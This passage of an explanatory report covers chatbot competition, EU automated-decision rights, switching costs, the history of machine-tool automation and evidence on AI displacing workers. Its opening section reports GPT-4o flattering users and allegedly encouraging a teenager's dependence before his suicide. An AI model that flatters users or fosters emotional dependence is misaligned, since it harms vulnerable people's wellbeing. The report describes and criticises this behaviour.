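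That version still flattered people more than OpenAI wanted. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, which gave flattering answers less than 6% of the time in a test designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users were upset. Some missed GPT-4o's style for creative writing, and others described losing a friend or partner. Sam Altman said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology. Within about a day OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

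OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. From September it passed emotionally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model, which led to new complaints. It removed GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

Users' attachment therefore worked as a switching cost, even though GPT-5 was in the same app and cost nothing extra. It helped keep in service a model that its developer considered worse in an important respect. But the lock-in was weak, since most users switched within months and OpenAI could end it whenever it chose.

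Competition probably made OpenAI less willing to disappoint these users. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the April update had done well in tests because people who used it were more likely to come back each day. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is fairly direct evidence that competition worked against safety, though a company without rivals would also have wanted people to use its product more.

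GPT-4o may have caused serious harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Other families filed similar lawsuits. Such cases are hard to judge because many people in distress talk to chatbots, and some would have come to harm anyway.

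### Explanations and human review in Europe

European law gives people some rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill or on competition. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A company can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to review it, give their own side and contest the result.

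The EU's highest court has interpreted these rights broadly. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a bank can't avoid the rules just by having an employee sign the refusal. In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025 that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data had been used. A complicated formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company says the method is a trade secret, as the makers of COMPAS did in the United States, a regulator or court decides how much it must disclose.

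The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a significant decision, even if a person makes the final choice. High-risk uses include hiring, education and lending. Most obligations for these systems were due to start in August 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending moved to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The new right to an explanation will probably have little effect until the rules apply, because the delay also covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

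The Commission also proposed to loosen the GDPR. The proposal would let a company make an automated decision that was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, though people could still ask for human review. It would also make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent. These changes were in a separate bill, which lawmakers were still debating when they agreed to delay the AI Act.

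These rights do little for someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot, because advice is not a decision about that person. They matter more if an employer uses the same kind of model to reject job applicants. Even then, a truthful explanation may be hard to give because these models are opaque.

### How easily can people leave?

Another GDPR right lets people take some of their data to a different service. This is useful to chatbot users because memory features can make switching harder. A chatbot that stores details of someone's job, diet and unfinished projects gives more relevant answers, and a user who switches has to provide those details again. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on users' past conversations as well as specifically saved facts.

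However, a chatbot's memories of a user are much easier to move than a network of friends. Users can ask their old chatbot to write down what it remembers and paste the text into a new one. In March 2026 both Anthropic and Google introduced tools to help with this. Someone who left Facebook needed their friends to move too, but a chatbot user can switch on their own or use two chatbots at once.

The evidence so far suggests that users switch chatbots. ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87% at the start of 2025 to 64.5% a year later, while Gemini's rose from under 6% to 21.5%, according to the analytics company Similarweb. Some of this change reflects new users and people who use both. Clearer evidence of switching came at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI made an agreement with the US Defense Department that many people opposed. The number of Americans deleting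 the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled in a day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

If people can leave this easily, Srinivasan's theory implies that chatbot companies should be competing to protect privacy. Yet training on chats by default has become standard, probably because users don't see it. Competition can only reward protections that people notice and understand. GPT-4o's admirers noticed within hours that the model was gone, but a change in training terms makes no visible difference to the next answer. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

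People discuss illness, grief and legal trouble with chatbots despite the weak protections, and users bear the risk if a company reuses the conversation or somebody steals it. So far no regulator, lawsuit or rival has ended training on users' conversations by default.

Christakis proposes a clearly labelled "Sealed Mode" for such conversations, with no training or advertising, short storage and very limited staff access. It would let people see and compare a protection that is now buried in the settings. Some companies already offer temporary or private chats that they don't use for training, but users have to know about them and remember to turn them on before typing.

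## Machines that replace workers and machines that assist them

Workers usually have no say in which machines their employer buys, whereas a chatbot user can switch to another company. Some economists argue that companies are developing too much AI that takes over people's work and too little that helps people do it better, and that this direction could become hard to change. Data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI has begun to reduce some kinds of employment, but they don't show that competition between developers is the cause or that the direction of development is locked in.

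### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The best-known precedent comes from machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into parts. In the 1940s a skilled machinist read a drawing and guided the cutter by hand. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to guide the cutter automatically.

General Electric demonstrated a method called record-playback in 1947. A machinist made one part while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat those movements to within a thousandth of an inch. A second method, numerical control, came from a project that MIT ran for the US Air Force. A programmer used the drawing of a part to work out every movement the cutter had to make, then put the instructions on tape. Similarly, a player piano roll can be made by recording a pianist or by marking the notes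 of a score on paper.

Both methods reduced the need for skilled labour, because a less skilled worker could run the machine once the tape existed. But each new part needed a new tape. With record-playback a machinist made it on the factory floor, and with numerical control a programmer could make it in an office.

Noble (2011) argues in *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, that numerical control did not win on its merits. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, some of which a machinist could not cut by hand. When few companies would buy the new machines, it ordered 105 for its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. By one estimate, this brought public spending on the technology to more than $62 million. Yet Thomas Edwards, the Air Force's first monitor of the MIT project, had thought record-playback would probably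 be much cheaper because it needed no high-speed computer.

Noble's more controversial claim is that managers wanted to take control away from machinists. General Electric lost a bitter strike in 1946, and one of its engineers, Earl Troup, later objected that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Ford faced a similar choice in 1972, when a supervisor named Ralph Kuhn traced a model of a car part with an inspection machine and had a control tape in ten minutes. Ford's usual computer method could take days, but the company dropped Kuhn's method. Noble blames managers who didn't want machinists to do the programming, and specialists who had already spent heavily on the computer method.

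### Was numerical control simply better?

People who saw General Electric's demonstrations had practical objections too. The tape copied any error in the original, recording occupied a machine that could have been making parts, and the parts could be no better than a machinist's own work. Noble replies that more than 90% of metalworking was within a machinist's ability and that further development could have fixed many of the faults. He may be right, but much of the evidence about motives comes from interviews decades later, and nobody compared a mature version of record-playback with numerical control.

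According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in Technology and Culture, most academic reviews of Noble's book were positive, but the historian David Brody found it dogmatic and pointed to a gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted. Merritt Roe Smith, another historian, admired the research but thought it neglected economic explanations.

A sharper challenge came from the industry in December 1984, when B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die technology company, wrote to The New York Review of Books that small workshops had chosen numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and estimated that small workshops had about 90% of the numerically controlled machines. The journalist James Fallows answered with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees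 had 60% of these machines. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so by then numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general.

The same machines could leave workers with more or less control. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* gives the example of Norway, where machine operators also trained as programmers. Adler's *Automation and skill* (1987) concluded from newer research that automation generally worked best when it enhanced people's skills.

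Air Force money gave numerical control its early lead, but the expensive Air Force version did not last. In 1973 fewer than 1% of American machine tools used numerical control. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, describe how Japanese companies developed cheaper machines without the costly position sensors. At first these machines were not precise enough for aircraft, but they were good enough for most other industries. Japan became the largest producer of computer-controlled lathes in 1975. By 1981 it had more than 60% of the world market, and the United States had about 10%.

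Competition therefore ended the dominance of a badly suited design, but it did not bring back record-playback. That method did survive for years in industrial robots, which workers programmed by guiding the arm through a movement.

### What happens to jobs when a machine takes over a task

In the model by Acemoglu and Restrepo that Mateos-Garcia drew on, the economy is a large collection of tasks, and a new technology changes the demand for workers in three main ways:

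- **Displacement:** a machine takes over a task, which reduces demand for the people who did it.
- **Productivity:** the product gets cheaper or better, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things. This raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks.
- **New tasks:** the technology creates work that did not exist before.

The Gradient describes all three effects at Amazon. The company's recommendation system displaced the staff who wrote book reviews and made each dollar spent on the website more valuable, and the broader technology it belonged to created new work such as labelling data.

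Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre systems that worried Mateos-Garcia "so-so" automation. Suppose a product needs one task that costs $20 by hand and $30 of other human work. The company sells the product at cost, and customers spend $50,000 a day on it whatever its price.

| | Task done by hand | $19 machine | $5 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the product | $50 | $49 | $35 |
| Products sold per day | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,429 |
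| Paid to workers per day | $50,000 | $30,600 | $42,900 |

Both machines replace workers in the same task. The $19 machine barely lowers the price, so sales hardly grow and workers lose almost $20,000 a day in wages. The $5 machine creates much more work in the remaining tasks, but not enough to offset the loss. With either machine, sales would have to rise by two-thirds to restore the original wage bill. Such a rise is conceivable with the $5 machine, which cuts the price by 30%, but not with the $19 machine, which cuts it by only 2%. New tasks could also close the gap, for example if the company used some of the savings to offer customised products.

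Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the effect of new tasks fell to 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers, so some of what they count as displacement may have had other causes, such as weaker unions or companies with more market power.

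Computer-controlled machine tools fall between the two machines in the example. Boustan and colleagues compared American industries from 1970 to 2010 by the types of machine tool they had used in 1958, because some types became computer-controlled much sooner than others. Industries that had relied more on the types computerized sooner became more productive but employed fewer production workers. In the places most affected, growth in other manufacturing, wholesale and retail jobs made up for the jobs men lost in metalworking. Workers who had to change industry may still have lost pay or seniority.

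### Why companies might automate too much

So-so automation is not always a mistake. Companies would choose the $5 machine if they could, but a so-so machine may be the best one available. *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that companies and researchers put too much effort into automation because they do not bear its full costs or receive the full benefits of the alternatives.

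In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that the better machines imitate people, the more easily employers can do without workers, who then lose bargaining power as well as wages. He calls this a trap because the workers have the most reason to change direction but no longer have the power to do so. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is a modest goal. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and free time, but no vaccines or aircraft.

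Four mechanisms might push developers towards replacement.

Taxes are the easiest to measure. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Suppose $4 of the cost of the $20 task is tax, so that the worker's time is worth $16, and the $19 machine is untaxed. The company saves $1 by buying the machine, but the economy spends $19 to free up $16 worth of work.

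The goals researchers set themselves may matter too. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to the ambition to match or surpass people, which they find in the mission statements of leading laboratories. A test of whether a model can pass a medical exam on its own does not measure how much it helps a doctor. If developers compete on such tests, they will improve what the tests measure.

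Machines that replace workers can also be easier to sell. Software that does a $50,000 job for $10,000 offers an obvious saving. A tool at the same price that doubled the employee's output could be worth just as much, but the employer would have to measure the improvement and find a use for the extra work. Brynjolfsson adds that managers find it simpler to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new one that combines people and machines.

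The case for blaming rivalry between AI developers is the weakest. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) blames an arms race between developers for rushed releases and insecure jobs. It cites a study in which job posts for freelance writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that AI replaced some work, but not that developers would have built something else with less competition. Rivalry between employers could matter more. If one company cuts its customer service costs, its competitors may have to follow even if they would rather keep their staff.

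### Why the two are hard to tell apart

Companies also make money from technology that helps people. Siddarth and colleagues themselves give personal computers and search engines as examples. AI coding assistants sold well because they help programmers. In one experiment that Hazra and colleagues cite, programmers with an assistant finished a task 55.8% faster.

But a tool that assists one worker can replace another. If programmers became that much faster at everything they do, four of them could do the work of nine. Whether the other five would lose their jobs depends on how much more software people want, which the tool's developer can't know in advance.

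A machine that replaces some workers' skills can also assist other workers. *The Turing Transformation* (2023), by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, gives the example of London's taxi drivers, who spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which hurt them but allowed many other people to drive passengers for a living. Record-playback also had both effects, since it kept one machinist at the centre of production by making others unnecessary.

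This is a serious problem for any policy that would tax "replacing" AI or subsidise "assisting" AI. It is less of a problem for equalising taxes on labour and machines, because nobody would have to classify the technology.

### How people use AI

Anthropic's Economic Index measures how people use Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the person hands over a task and has little further involvement, and as augmentation if they work with the model, for example to revise a draft or learn about a subject.

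| Report | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 43% | 57% |
| September 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| January 2026 | 45% | 52% |

The balance between automation and assistance changed direction within a year, so the technology doesn't appear locked in to replacing workers. New features or different users could explain the changes. However, among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use was automation in the September 2025 report.

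These figures describe conversations rather than effects on jobs. A manager's request for a finished memo counts as automation, even if the manager spends the hour saved with customers. A lawyer may lose a client when someone learns to draft a contract with Claude, but that conversation counts as augmentation. The figures also cover only one company's products, and an AI model classified the conversations.

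### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records come closer to measuring the effect on employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. The data covered millions of American workers. The paper found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

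The comparison allowed for shocks that hit a whole company, such as higher interest rates, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the result. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, with no similar fall where they mostly used it for augmentation. This is the best evidence so far that the distinction matters for jobs. However, the measure of automation came from Anthropic's index and shares its weaknesses, and the payroll data didn't show which employers used AI. Companies may also have cut junior hiring for other reasons that affected the same occupations.

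Other studies have found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. By the end of 2024, chatbots had made no detectable difference to either, and the results ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of the workers, including teachers who had to check whether pupils had used AI for their homework. Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones, and average pay and hours can stay the same while companies hire fewer beginners.

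A study that Anthropic published in March 2026 fits both results. Using an American household survey, it found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI. But people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in those occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. If AI is reducing employment, it seems to do so mainly by leading companies to open fewer jobs, which is harder to see than layoffs.

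### Call centres

Customer service should be a good test, because AI can either help the person who answers the phone or answer it instead. Fortune (2026) reports a study which found that a tool that suggested replies to support staff raised their productivity by 14%. Beginners gained the most because the tool, like record-playback, passed on what the best workers did.

At that rate 88 people could do the work of 100, so even an assisting tool can reduce employment unless demand grows. Demand did grow for a long time. Call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that language technology makes it easier to trade labour between countries. AI could therefore move jobs abroad as well as eliminate them.

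By October 2026, call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth, according to Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The Philippines may be an exception. In November, The Straits Times cited the industry's association as saying that contact centres and other outsourcing companies there had added about 60,000 workers in 2025. That is growth of roughly 3%, well below the average of the previous decade if both figures cover the same companies.

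Revelio's figures show that the sector is shrinking, but not how much of the decline AI caused. They also do not separate chatbots that replaced staff from tools that let fewer staff handle the same number of calls. The difference may not matter much to someone who has to take a worse-paid job, but it matters for the argument about direction, because a policy that favoured assisting tools might not have saved the job.

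### What would make replacement hard to reverse

An employer that replaces its staff with a machine can hire people again if the machine works poorly. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. Calls then increased, and in August the bank apologised and offered the workers their jobs back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had promoted its chatbot as doing the work of 700 people. It started recruiting human agents again in 2025 because its service had got worse.

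Both companies changed course while experienced people were still available. It would be harder after ten years, if few people had learned the job. Researchers have measured some loss of skill:

- At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before the clinics introduced it, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed.
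- In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils, those who had practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam than those who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

By contrast, when the AI tool in the call-centre study stopped working, support staff who had used it still performed better than before, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. Whether people lose skills seems to depend on how the tool works and how they use it. None of these studies measured how long it would take to rebuild a lost skill or what that would cost.

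Fewer jobs for beginners could do more lasting damage. Junior programmers and lawyers learn from routine work that AI can now do, and each employer has an incentive to let other employers train them. If most employers did this, experienced workers would become scarce several years later, unless AI could replace them too by then. The payroll data are consistent with this process having started, but nobody has yet measured a shortage.

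Workplaces and training also adapt to new machines. Boustan and colleagues found that American colleges expanded their courses in computer-controlled machine tools after the tools spread. A company that designs its offices, contracts and software around AI agents may likewise find it expensive to bring people back. The huge investment in data centres is less of an obstacle to switching, because the same chips can run a model that replaces a clerk or one that helps them. No study has measured these switching costs for AI.

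Some evidence supports Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power. Boustan and colleagues found that the job losses from computer-controlled machine tools fell mainly on workers who didn't belong to a union. Unionised companies may have adopted the machines more slowly or reduced their workforce more gradually. Either way, organised workers had some influence over how the technology affected them, and they could lose that influence if AI made them easier to replace.

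### Rivalry, lock-in and who pays

Rivalry between developers explains little in either case. Air Force funding and employers' conflicts with unions did more to shape machine tools. The tax advantage for AI and employers' wish to save on wages would exist even if only one company sold AI. Competition may speed up automation without changing its direction.

Numerical control became the standard for machine tools, but nobody has shown that record-playback would have served industry better. So far, AI is not locked in to replacing people, since the same model can replace or assist them and some employers have changed their minds within weeks. Future lock-in would most likely come from a shortage of people with the skills to resume the work.

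AI that replaces workers has spread fastest in work such as customer service and freelance writing, where a single mistake usually does limited harm. This fits the prediction about sectors, but the main harm is to workers, who neither buy nor sell the AI. Young people who never get a first job in their field may not know that AI was the reason.

Employers still face pressure to replace workers with machines. Taxing labour and machines equally would remove one cause of that pressure, and slower adoption, which Acemoglu and Lensman argue for, would give workers more time to adjust. Paying employers to train beginners might be more urgent, because governments can change tax rates in a year but beginners take much longer to become experienced workers.
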